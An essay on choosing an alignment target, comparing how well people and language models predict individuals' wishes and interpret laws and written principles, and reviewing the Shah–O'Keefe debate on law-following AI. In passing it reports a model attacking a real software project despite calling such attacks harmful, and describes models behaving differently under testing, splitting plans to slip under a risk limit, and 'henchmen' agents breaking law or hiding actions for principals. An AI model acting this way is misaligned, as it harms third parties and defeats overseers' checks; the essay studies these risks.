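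Taking a side also seems to create optimism. In experiments in the 1990s, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned students to one side of a dispute, and the students tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. The students hadn't chosen their side, so selection can't explain the result. A neutral forecaster may avoid the problem, as Lera and colleagues' model of civil cases did in its most confident predictions.

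A lawyer who advises a client before the client acts is also closer to neutral, since there is no opponent yet. Such advice is the kind of legal judgment most relevant to deciding whether to do something, but these studies didn't test it.

### One standard and many judges

Nearly all the survey questions were about rules. Anyone can look up whether a state has an income tax or lets employers dismiss people at will, and the answer is fixed. But a person can know the text of a standard by heart and still not know how someone will apply it.

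American asylum law requires applicants to show a "well-founded fear" of persecution for one of five reasons, such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often different officials granted asylum under this standard. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5 percent chance of success with one judge and an 88 percent chance with another.

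Suppose those two judges heard equal numbers of Colombian cases. A forecaster who knew only the law and the overall grant rate would always predict refusal and be right about 54 percent of the time. One who also knew which judge had each case would predict refusal from the first and approval from the second, and would be right about 92 percent of the time. This is the largest improvement from knowing about an individual in any study covered so far, even though the judges' task is officially to apply the law. These two judges are extreme, though, and most fall somewhere between them.

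Later data show that the differences remain after accounting for who applies where. The US Government Accountability Office (2016), in *Asylum*, estimated the chance of success before different immigration judges for an applicant with the same average characteristics. It varied by 47 percentage points for people who had come forward to apply and by 57 points for people who applied as a defense against deportation.

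Some of this disagreement is about whether to believe the applicant, which decides many asylum cases. Two judges who read "well-founded fear" identically could still disagree about that. Asylum law also has a rule that people must apply within a year of arriving. Judges can check the dates, so they should differ much less over this rule, except when an applicant claims "extraordinary circumstances" for being late, because that exception is also a standard.

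### Readers of the same text

Experiments on reading legal texts remove disputes about the facts by giving everyone the same story. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) gave people short disputes about whether the words of a contract covered an event, and asked how they interpreted the words and how many others would agree. Readers often disagreed, and they tended to overestimate how many others shared their interpretation. Judges made the same mistake. A reader who finds a text clear may therefore not realize that many others are just as sure it means the opposite.

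Someone who relies on a written rule without asking how others read it can't tell whether most people share his reading. If 60 percent of readers think a policy covers a flooded basement and 40 percent think it doesn't, a reader in the 40 percent has no sense that he is in the minority. A husband who is sure his wife would like the kitchen he has picked is in much the same position, because feeling sure doesn't show him whether she would agree.

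Rules are easier to agree on when readers stick to the literal wording. If a café bans dogs to keep the place quiet, bringing in a silent guide dog breaks the letter of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey experiment on such conflicts across 15 countries. People mostly followed the letter when deciding whether someone had broken the rule, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries. Much of that variation came from how far people let their moral opinion of the act affect their answer. Legal experts let it affect them less than the public did, and read the rules more literally.

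The researchers also had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for giving the same answer without communicating, which made them follow the literal wording more closely. People who disagree about a rule's purpose, or about whether an act was wrong, can still expect each other to notice what the words say. That supports Cullen O'Keefe's view that law is more definite than human values, at least for rules. But people can agree on a reading and still be wrong, and a court that considers the purpose of the café's rule may let the guide dog in.

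## Tests of AI systems on individual preferences and on written rules

An AI system may be good at different things from the people in these studies. It hasn't spent years watching a spouse's reactions, but it can read everything a person has written down and reread an entire statute or specification each time it applies one. Researchers have tested language models on patients' treatment choices and Supreme Court rulings. Other recent tests are closer to an assistant's everyday work, such as predicting someone's opinions, deciding which data a user would share, and applying a developer's published principles.

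### Simulating a person from an interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and told it to answer the survey as that person would. The current version of the work uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

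| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Majority guess | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Open model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

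Knowing someone's age, race, sex and politics hardly improved on the majority guess, but an interview added ten points. People's own consistency was about 20 points above the majority guess, and the model with both the interview and the survey answers closed two-thirds of that gap. The young couples who predicted each other's taste in dishes, films and kitchens closed about a ninth of the equivalent gap, and the older couples did worse than the majority guess.

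This comparison favors the model, because the couples had to predict reactions to unfamiliar things, while the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped closely with the interview. Even so, the interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a model can infer that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

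Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency, which can make a result look better than it is. On that measure, the model with both sources scores 72.8 / 79.5 = 92 percent. But the majority guess, which uses no information about the individual, scores 59.3 / 79.5 = 75 percent.

A better check is whether the model's answers are closer to the person's than to a generic American's. Given only demographic facts, the model matched the person's real answers 61 percent of the time and those of a model with no information about the person 75 percent of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73 percent of the time and the model with no information 64 percent of the time, so it had learned something about the individual.

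The interview and survey answers didn't help the model predict what participants did with money in five economic games played for real stakes. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

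### Predicting answers to new questions

The interview results are much better than those from some other simulations. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Researchers use it to build "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would. The first twins reached 87 percent of the participants' own retest consistency.

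*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of people from that dataset with those of their digital twins in 19 new studies. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

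Twins with a person's full record scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.746 for a model with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for one with no information about the person. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the score. The measure is generous, since random answers scored 0.629, and someone who always picked the midpoint of a scale would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along it.

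The twins did slightly better when measured by correlation. For each question, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information, so the record helped the twins reflect differences between people, but not by much.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much stronger results with 500 members of a long-running German household panel. Their best twins scored 78.8 percent on the same partial-credit measure, and the best correlation was 0.59. One likely reason is that the panel asks about jobs, families, household equipment and how people spend their time, so some answers can be predicted from others. The surrogates in the Wisconsin trial had a similar advantage. The American twins had to answer questions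 from new experiments that were further from anything in their records.

A simulation can also match a group's overall results without accurately predicting its members' choices. Suppose 60 of 100 people would accept an offer, and their 100 digital twins also produce 60 acceptances. The totals would still match if someone shuffled the twins' answers at random, but a twin's answer would then be no help in predicting its own person's choice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce the average effects in experiments but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and fuller records improved some scores but didn't reliably make the twins a useful substitute for asking people.

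### Predicting what a user would permit

An agent booking a flight may need the user's name, date of birth and card number. If the travel site also asks for a passport number, the agent has to decide whether the user would mind sharing it. This decision is closer to Rohin Shah's claim than an opinion survey is, because it concerns a particular act done on someone's behalf.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it which data it could share in a range of situations. The researchers then used OpenAI's o3-mini to predict further decisions by the same people. They gave it each person's earlier decisions, along with predictions from a second model trained on the decisions of similar users.

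*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,000 people from five earlier studies of privacy and AI. The models received what these people had said about their experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, but none of their earlier decisions about sharing data. One of the five studies is apparently the one by Wu and colleagues. The first majority guess in the table is calculated from their counts.

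| Test | Majority guess | Best result without earlier decisions | With earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 69.3% | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| Flemings and Annavaram, all five studies | 48.8% | 40.4% | Not tested |
| Flemings and Annavaram, agent permissions only | 54.0% | 42.7% | Not tested |

In both tests, models given a person's background but not their past decisions did worse than guessing the majority answer. Flemings and Annavaram point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were given no one's answers. But a developer with a few hundred users could easily collect some answers. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference.

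People's general statements about privacy are a poor guide to their behavior. One participant agreed that online companies' requests for personal information were usually bothersome, but also reported often sharing names, phone numbers or similar details with chatbots. In many of the tests, models predicted people's decisions less well from privacy attitudes alone than from past experience with AI. Patients' statements about their values had a similar weakness.

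Past decisions helped much more. In Wu and colleagues' test, seeing a person's decisions from one to four earlier situations raised accuracy from 66.9 to 77.7 percent. With the full history, accuracy reached 85.1 percent, and kappa works out to about 0.67.

Out of 100 requests, people would allow about 69 and refuse 31. The model with the full history would wrongly share data in about 5 cases and wrongly withhold it in about 10. The user may need only a moment to correct a wrong refusal, but can't take back a passport number once the agent has shared it.

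The model's confidence helped show which of its predictions were likely to be right. Its most confident predictions, which covered about a quarter of the requests, were right 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 85.1 percent overall. Accepting only those predictions would have left the other requests to the user. On most questions, the dating couples' confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right.

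These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Wu and colleagues kept only the decisions that people had marked as "always share" or "never share", which removed the cases people wanted to decide one at a time. For entertainment and smart-home data, about 85 percent of participants also either allowed everything or refused everything, so one or two past answers would be enough to predict the rest. For travel, finance and shopping, only 32 to 44 percent did so.

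A correct prediction could also repeat a user's mistake. When the imaginary assistant wrongly described data as necessary for a task, participants shared it 78 percent of the time. A model that learns from these decisions will predict that they'll share the data again, even though they might object if they knew the task didn't require it.

### Learning a person's priorities from examples

Language models don't always learn well from a person's past choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependents. The researchers showed eight language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20. They also fitted two simple statistical models separately to each person's 20 examples.

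| Predictor | Without examples | With 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Four of the eight language models did better with the examples and four did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best language model, but the small neural network beat it by 18 points. The 20 choices therefore contained plenty of information about the person that the language models failed to use.

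The language models may have relied too much on existing priorities about who should get a kidney, whereas the fitted models started with none. In a related test, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor patients with fewer dependents, while most people favored those with more. If 20 examples aren't enough to overcome such a tendency, a language model will make much the same mistake as a husband who projects his own tastes onto his wife.

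The type of question probably matters too. It is easy to learn from examples that someone refuses every request for financial data, but predicting the kidney choices requires working out how a person weighs ten years of age against two drinks a day. GPT-4 still gained a few points from examples with the simulated kidney patients.

All the language models in this test are now old, and current ones might do better. An AI agent that can run code could also fit a small statistical model to a user's choices and use its predictions. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model has learned someone's priorities just because it has seen examples of them.

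Dickerson and colleagues also let the models answer that they would flip a coin. The models gave this answer much less often than people did. An assistant that did the same would tend to give a definite prediction even for a user who has no settled preference.

### How far models agree about written principles

Models can also disagree about what a written rule requires. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know about it wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors to keep them safe inside. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it eventually released them because keeping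 them longer might do more harm than good, a decision the law's wording could also support.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured such disagreements using a real document, OpenAI's published specification for its models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. In one, a user has to address the board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. An assistant can't fully follow these instructions and also be candid about the uncertainty.

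Five OpenAI models answered a sample of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole specification and judged whether each answer complied with it, broke it or was ambiguous. Any two judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. These figures imply that judges giving the same mix of verdicts at random would have agreed about 48 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's principles.

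The choice of judge can therefore change the result a great deal. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models broke or nearly broke the specification in 9.7 percent of cases when at least two judges had to object to each answer. The figure rose to 49.4 percent when one judge's objection was enough.

As with court cases, the results depend heavily on which requests are selected. In a random sample of Zhang and colleagues' requests, all five models' answers passed 76.1 percent of the time. Among requests on which the models had given sharply different answers, all five passed only 17.9 percent of the time. Even the random sample contained only requests designed to create a conflict. Most requests people make of an assistant, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, probably raise no question under the specification. The 70 percent agreement therefore applies only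 to hard cases.

A specification can also be too loose to guide a model even when the judges agree. In some cases, models took very different approaches to the same request and every answer passed, but the specification had no guidance for choosing the best one.

He and colleagues tested two methods, both borrowed from law, for getting models to agree more often on how to apply a principle. The first repeatedly rewrites an ambiguous principle until a panel of models disagrees less about how to apply it, much as an agency issues regulations to clarify a vague statute. The second keeps the principle's wording but gives the models rules for interpreting it, like those courts use to read statutes. On 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots, both methods made the models' verdicts significantly more consistent.

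More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily better, as in the example of the café that bans dogs. To check whether the models interpreted a principle correctly, researchers would need verdicts from the people who wrote it or from someone with authority to settle its meaning.

The judges also had an easier task than a model at work, which has to notice for itself that a rule applies. Constitutional AI gives little direct practice at this. The model criticizes an answer using a randomly chosen principle and, as He and colleagues point out, the method doesn't explicitly check whether that principle applies. The permission tests don't require the model to notice when a rule applies either, since a tool has already requested the data and the model only has to predict yes or no.

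The two kappas measure different things, so they can't show whether models understand users or written principles better. The kappa of 0.67 for permissions measures how well predictions matched users' decisions after the researchers removed the undecided cases. The kappa of 0.42 for the specification measures how well models agreed with one another on requests chosen to be difficult. A fair comparison would give the same model a sample of ordinary tasks, then ask the user which actions he minded and ask the people who wrote the specification which actions broke it.

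### Judging an act and acting on the judgment

A model can recognize what someone wants and still give advice that hardly reflects it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases, one about cancer treatment and one about chest discomfort. Each case came with either a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or no stated preference. The models recommended treatment and rated how aggressive their recommendation was from 1 to 5.

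All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible shift. Where a preference clearly pointed toward more or less aggressive treatment, the ratings moved in the expected direction 62.5 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 75 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, and 100 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

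The choice of model often affected recommendations more than the patient's stated preference did. When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A patient who wanted cautious treatment could therefore get more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than a patient who stated no preference would get from Claude.

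A small shift isn't always a mistake. Some patients need the same urgent tests whatever they think about risk, and a few of the statements, such as one about wanting more say in decisions, don't clearly call for more or less aggressive treatment. Statements about risk and quality of life moved the ratings more than the average statement did. The test also covered only two cases and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Even so, agreement in words was a poor sign that the advice had changed. When Basu made GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before giving advice, its ratings moved slightly less than before. When it had to score each treatment against those values, its ratings moved slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

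Something similar may happen with written rules. OpenAI trains its models to follow its specification, yet on 23.9 percent of the randomly sampled requests, at least one of the five models failed Zhang and colleagues' check. Some of these failures may only reflect how the judges read the specification. Researchers could ask each model whether its own answer complies, to learn whether it misunderstood the specification or understood it but didn't follow it.

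In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute investigated a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When the institute asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, but it still carried out attacks when the institute replayed the scenario. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent.

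## What the evidence means for choosing an alignment target

An alignment target is whatever developers want an AI system to be faithful to, such as a person's wishes, the law or a written set of principles. Rohin Shah and Cullen O'Keefe were arguing about which target to choose in early 2020 when Shah said he found a person he knows easier to judge than the law.

### The exchange between Shah and O'Keefe

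The discussion began online when Michael St Jules asked whether developers could build legal limits into a powerful AI system, for example by allowing only actions with less than a 0.0001 chance of breaking any law. Shah answered that nobody can write a clear definition of lawbreaking into a program. Developers could instead train a system to recognize illegal acts, he said, but then they might as well train it to recognize what its user wants, which would make it much more useful.

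O'Keefe thought the law might be easier to learn than human values. The law has authoritative texts that anyone can obtain, and courts that settle disputes about them. It also has fairly formal ways of deciding which source prevails when two conflict, whereas a system trained on human values would have to work out whose statement of those values counts most.

Shah agreed that "human values" would be harder than law, and said the problem might have no solution. But his aim was narrower: he wanted a system that does what a person wants done without deceiving or manipulating them. He imagined a law that required AI systems to do what they believe their users want and never deceive them. A system that obeyed only that law would already meet his aim, and obeying every other law as well seemed to him a lot harder. He then added his remark about the person he knows.

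O'Keefe disputed the comparison between one law and all of them. He argued that a system with general legal skills shouldn't find a thousand laws much harder than one, since lawyers can pick up an unfamiliar statute and advise a client on it. Real laws also come with many interpretations and worked examples. Shah replied that a system able to learn from all that material must understand language well, and would then also understand what people want. If he asked someone to manage his paperclip factory, he would expect them to know, without being told, that they shouldn't kill anyone.

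O'Keefe expected AI to master formal systems such as law before looser ones. Shah doubted this because GPT-2, a leading language model at the time, didn't seem especially literal. He was right, since today's models handle both statutes and casual requests. But this progress also weakened his first objection to law because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, nobody needs to translate statutes into code if a model can read them.

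O'Keefe and Shah disagreed less than it seems from their exchange. Both thought human values in general were the hardest target. O'Keefe accepted that his point about ranking sources mattered less if the aim was only for an agent to follow the instructions of its principal, the person it acts for. Shah said he felt better about a system learning the law than about one learning a single true set of values to optimize forever.

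They disagreed more about what to do when a principal wants something illegal. Shah would hold the owner responsible and give the police their own AI systems. O'Keefe worried that an AI agent could hide its actions better than a person, so owners would supervise it as little as possible and quietly benefit. AI police would also have to judge whether an agent's acts were legal, so he saw no reason to leave that judgment out of the agent. Shah answered that people can fire a chauffeur who refuses to speed and hire one who will. That is a good objection to making law-following voluntary, and O'Keefe and colleagues now want the law to require AI agents to follow the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

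### A principal's wishes

The best argument for this target is that most of an assistant's decisions are between legal options. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives an example, although it argues for aligning AI to law. You ask ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for May 30, 2027. The Indianapolis 500 is that day, and the best available room costs $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighboring Indianapolis is much cheaper. You may want the Speedway hotel if you're going to the race, but you will probably want the Indianapolis one if you dislike crowds. Both bookings are legal, so even a law-abiding assistant has to find out what you want.

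Law-following also depends on developers being able to make AI agents reliably do what their principals intend. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a principal who wants an agent to obey the law. If developers can't do this, the agent may break the law anyway.

Another participant, Anthony DiGiovanni, objected to Shah that people's wants can conflict with what they would value in the long term, and with the wants of others. Shah replied that he did mean what the user wants now, which can include help with thinking things over. This makes the target easier to hit, because the user can usually say whether the system got it right. It also means that the system would efficiently help someone bet his savings at two in the morning if he wanted to at the time.

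The main weakness of aligning an AI to its principals' wishes is that principals can want terrible things. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that will break the law to serve their principals. Knowing a principal's wishes better only makes such an agent more effective.

### The law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose an agent that stays loyal to its principal but limits what it will do for them according to the law. The law would therefore replace the developer's values as the basis for refusing requests, more than it would replace the principal's wishes.

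O'Keefe and colleagues want law to be the main constraint on an AI beyond its principal's intentions, though not the only one. Their case rests largely on legitimacy. In early 2024 Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to show a white couple while showing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that Google was imposing its employees' politics. A law has a better claim than a company to override a user, because elected legislators passed it and independent courts can review it.

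Boeglin would use law more widely, as a source of methods for working out what people want. Courts already have ways to interpret unclear instructions, such as default contract terms and the assumption that people mean something reasonable. The duty of loyalty would stop ChatGPT from choosing a hotel because the hotel pays OpenAI a higher commission. He also argues that centuries of disputes have tested these ideas, and that statutes and cases give developers many training examples.

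He adds that lawyers agree about legality more often than people agree about ethics. His evidence is that US appeals courts affirm over 90 percent of district court decisions. This evidence is weak because appeals courts defer to trial judges on many questions and often affirm rulings they wouldn't have made themselves.

Boeglin answers several objections. If the law is flawed, he argues, legislators should reform it for everyone, not only for AI. If the law leaves a question open, the agent can usually defer to the person it works for. The United States has hundreds of thousands of legal provisions, so he would let AI concentrate on those that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce.

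The last answer gives up some of the clarity that made law attractive, since the agent now has to judge which laws matter. Officials may also neglect a law that protects people with little power. The advice to reform bad laws is little help to people under a government that discriminates against them. Boeglin himself worries that AI could absorb such a government's values.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) argues that O'Keefe and colleagues haven't settled whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest harmful act the wording allows. One that follows the spirit has to work out the moral and social purpose of each law, which brings back the disagreements about values that law was supposed to avoid.

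A partial reply to this criticism is that an agent can work out what legislators were trying to achieve without sharing their aims, much as an accountant can apply a tax break she considers foolish. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent would need this kind of descriptive understanding of ethics. But lawyers often disagree about a law's purpose, so the criticism still applies to standards such as "reasonable care", though much less to rules such as a filing deadline.

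Hernandez Delgado also objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to expect law-following to be easier to train. A model might obey the law while developers are testing it and break it later. This problem affects every target, and studies of interpretation can't settle it. Claude Mythos 5 often judged an attack harmful when asked and still carried it out, so knowing what a target requires doesn't guarantee that a model will comply.

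### Written principles and trained judgment

AI companies have mostly chosen to write their own principles and train models to apply them with some judgment. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company treats it as the final authority on them. Anthropic contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgment and sound values that it can apply in context. The company grants that rules have benefits, such as being more transparent in advance.

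Anthropic relies mainly on Claude's judgment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants certain behavior to handle a wide range of new situations. The constitution still includes some hard constraints, and Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution.

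OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also removed most of the spec's detailed style rules.

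OpenAI's Model Spec gives considerable weight to the user's wishes, within limits that the company sets. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and a new section explains how models should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which prevail, and OpenAI tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking ones. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

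Microsoft's stated aims put more weight on control. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes advanced systems that work on particular problems within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

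The case for this mixed approach is that it can cover what the other targets miss. A company can forbid a harmful act that is still legal, tell the model to defer to the user's choice of hotel, and explain its reasons for both. It can also revise the document within months, while a legislature might take years to change a law.

But preferring judgment means preferring standards, and people often disagree about what a standard requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who learn what a rule means partly from earlier cases and turn to justice or policy when those cases support more than one answer. A company's worked examples could guide a model as earlier cases guide a judge, if they dealt with difficult questions. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what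 OpenAI wants in hard cases.

### A one-in-ten-thousand limit on lawbreaking

St Jules suggested his probability limit because the surest way for a system never to break the law is to do nothing. The system could take an action as long as the chance of breaking any law was below one in ten thousand. He wanted it to consider whether it would break the law, not just whether anyone would catch it.

Small risks add up when a system acts often. If it takes a million actions, each with a risk just under the limit, the expected number of violations is almost

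1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

If each action carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 percent after 10,000 actions. Most actions carry far less risk than this, so the actual number of violations could be much lower. But the rule would allow 100 violations per million actions, and a popular AI system could take a million actions very quickly.

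A stricter limit would make the problem of refusing too much worse. Suppose a careful lawyer is 99 percent sure that a tax deduction is lawful. The 1 percent chance that it is unlawful is a hundred times the limit, so the system couldn't claim the deduction. It would have to refuse almost anything that judges might disagree about, including most acts that a standard governs. Refusing isn't always safe either. As Shah pointed out, a self-driving car on the road has no obviously harmless default action.

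The limit also requires more precise probabilities than anyone can now produce for disputed questions. The model of civil litigation was still wrong 3 to 5 percent of the time when it was most confident. Ordinary acts are much easier to judge, but testing the estimates would require reviewers to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions. If they found no violations and judged legality almost perfectly, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in ten thousand.

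A system could also get around the limit by dividing a plan into small steps. A plan with a 1 percent chance of breaking the law exceeds the limit, but if the system splits it into 200 steps that each carry a 0.005 percent chance, every step passes. Developers would have to apply the limit to whole plans as well as to single actions.

St Jules also suggested separate limits for different laws, depending on the penalty. That would help a great deal, because 100 parking violations are tolerable and 100 killings are not. O'Keefe later proposed a procedure without a fixed number, which Boeglin reproduces:

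- If an action is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't take it.
- If it may be illegal, the agent gives a human or AI legal adviser all the relevant information, gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences, and weighs them against the benefit to its principal.
- Otherwise the agent goes ahead.

This would allow the tax deduction. But if the agent weighs only the likely consequences, it may break laws that carry small penalties or that officials seldom enforce, which St Jules wanted to prevent. The procedure also depends on the agent noticing that an action may be illegal, since otherwise it goes ahead without advice. Researchers have measured this ability the least, in both people and AI.

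O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent asked to predict how a court would rule must not count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, since none of these would make an illegal act legal. Some laws that bind the government also rarely come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

### How far the evidence about people applies to AI

Relatives make many mistakes about patients' wishes partly because the patient can no longer answer. An AI assistant can usually ask its user, so the surrogates' 68 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how well an assistant would serve someone who is available. It is more relevant when the user is unconscious, dead or out of reach.

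An assistant that can ask mainly needs to know when to do so. Let *p* be the chance that the user would object to an action, *L* the cost to the user of a mistake, and *c* the cost of an interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of time. If wrongly sharing a phone number would cost them the equivalent of $50, the assistant should ask first whenever the chance of an objection is above 1 percent. If a badly chosen font would cost $1 to fix, it should ask only when the chance is above 50 percent. The assistant can manage with a rough idea of the user's tastes if it can judge well how uncertain it is and what is at stake, so the studies of confidence matter more here than the studies of accuracy.

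Asking for permission has limits. ChatGPT's agent asks before consequential actions, but Boeglin doubts that this can last if people are to find assistants really useful. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight doesn't want to find dozens of questions in the morning. People also depend on the assistant's description of what they are approving, and most participants in the permission study shared data that the assistant had wrongly called necessary.

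Legal questions are harder to settle by asking. US federal courts don't give opinions on hypothetical cases, although some agencies will rule on a plan in advance. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, can tell a taxpayer how it will treat a proposed transaction, but this often takes months and other taxpayers can't rely on the answer. Published guidance is more useful to AI because one document can settle a question for every agent that reads it, whereas a user's answer settles it only for that user.

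The surveys of legal knowledge also apply poorly to an AI, because respondents answered from memory and an AI can look up the statute. Disagreement among people reading the same text is a better guide to the problems an AI would still have.

Personal familiarity may be the hardest thing to carry over to an AI assistant. A wife has seen her husband disappointed, embarrassed and ill, while an assistant may have seen only his spreadsheets and travel bookings. It may know millions of people, but only slightly. This gives it excellent base rates, which predict many everyday choices as well as a spouse can. They are least useful for people whose wishes are unusual.

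Scale makes such mistakes more serious. A default that suits 95 percent of 10 million users is wrong for the other 500,000. Relatives in different families make different mistakes, but a single model can repeat the same one for everybody. Similarly, an asylum judge who misreads a standard affects the cases in her court, while a widely used model would apply its misreading everywhere. But developers can correct a model once for all its users, which nobody can do with relatives or judges.

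### What accuracy leaves out

An AI system could predict everyone's wishes perfectly and still not know whose to follow. For example, an employee using an assistant provided by her company may want her messages kept private, while her employer wants to read them and a customer wants a copy. Under OpenAI's chain of command, OpenAI sets the boundaries, the business that builds the application directs the model within them, and the user directs it within the limits both have set. Boeglin would often put the user first instead, as an agent's duty of loyalty requires.

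An action that the user wants can also harm other people. The user can correct a mistaken booking, but a stranger whose savings an agent steals had no say in its instructions. Laws against theft and fraud exist largely to protect such people, so the case for using law as an alignment target is strongest here, even if other laws are hard to interpret. Some harms are still legal, such as sending a cruel but truthful message to a grieving neighbor, which may break no law. Companies' principles can cover some of these.

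People also need a way to challenge the target. Citizens can appeal a ruling or vote out the legislators who passed a law. Publishing a company's principles at least lets outsiders criticize them. The law professor Yuval Shany considers Anthropic's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. But Anthropic both writes the document and trains the model on it, and a user who thinks Claude has misread it has no independent court to appeal to.

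Law-following AI could concentrate power in a different way. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent behaves. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

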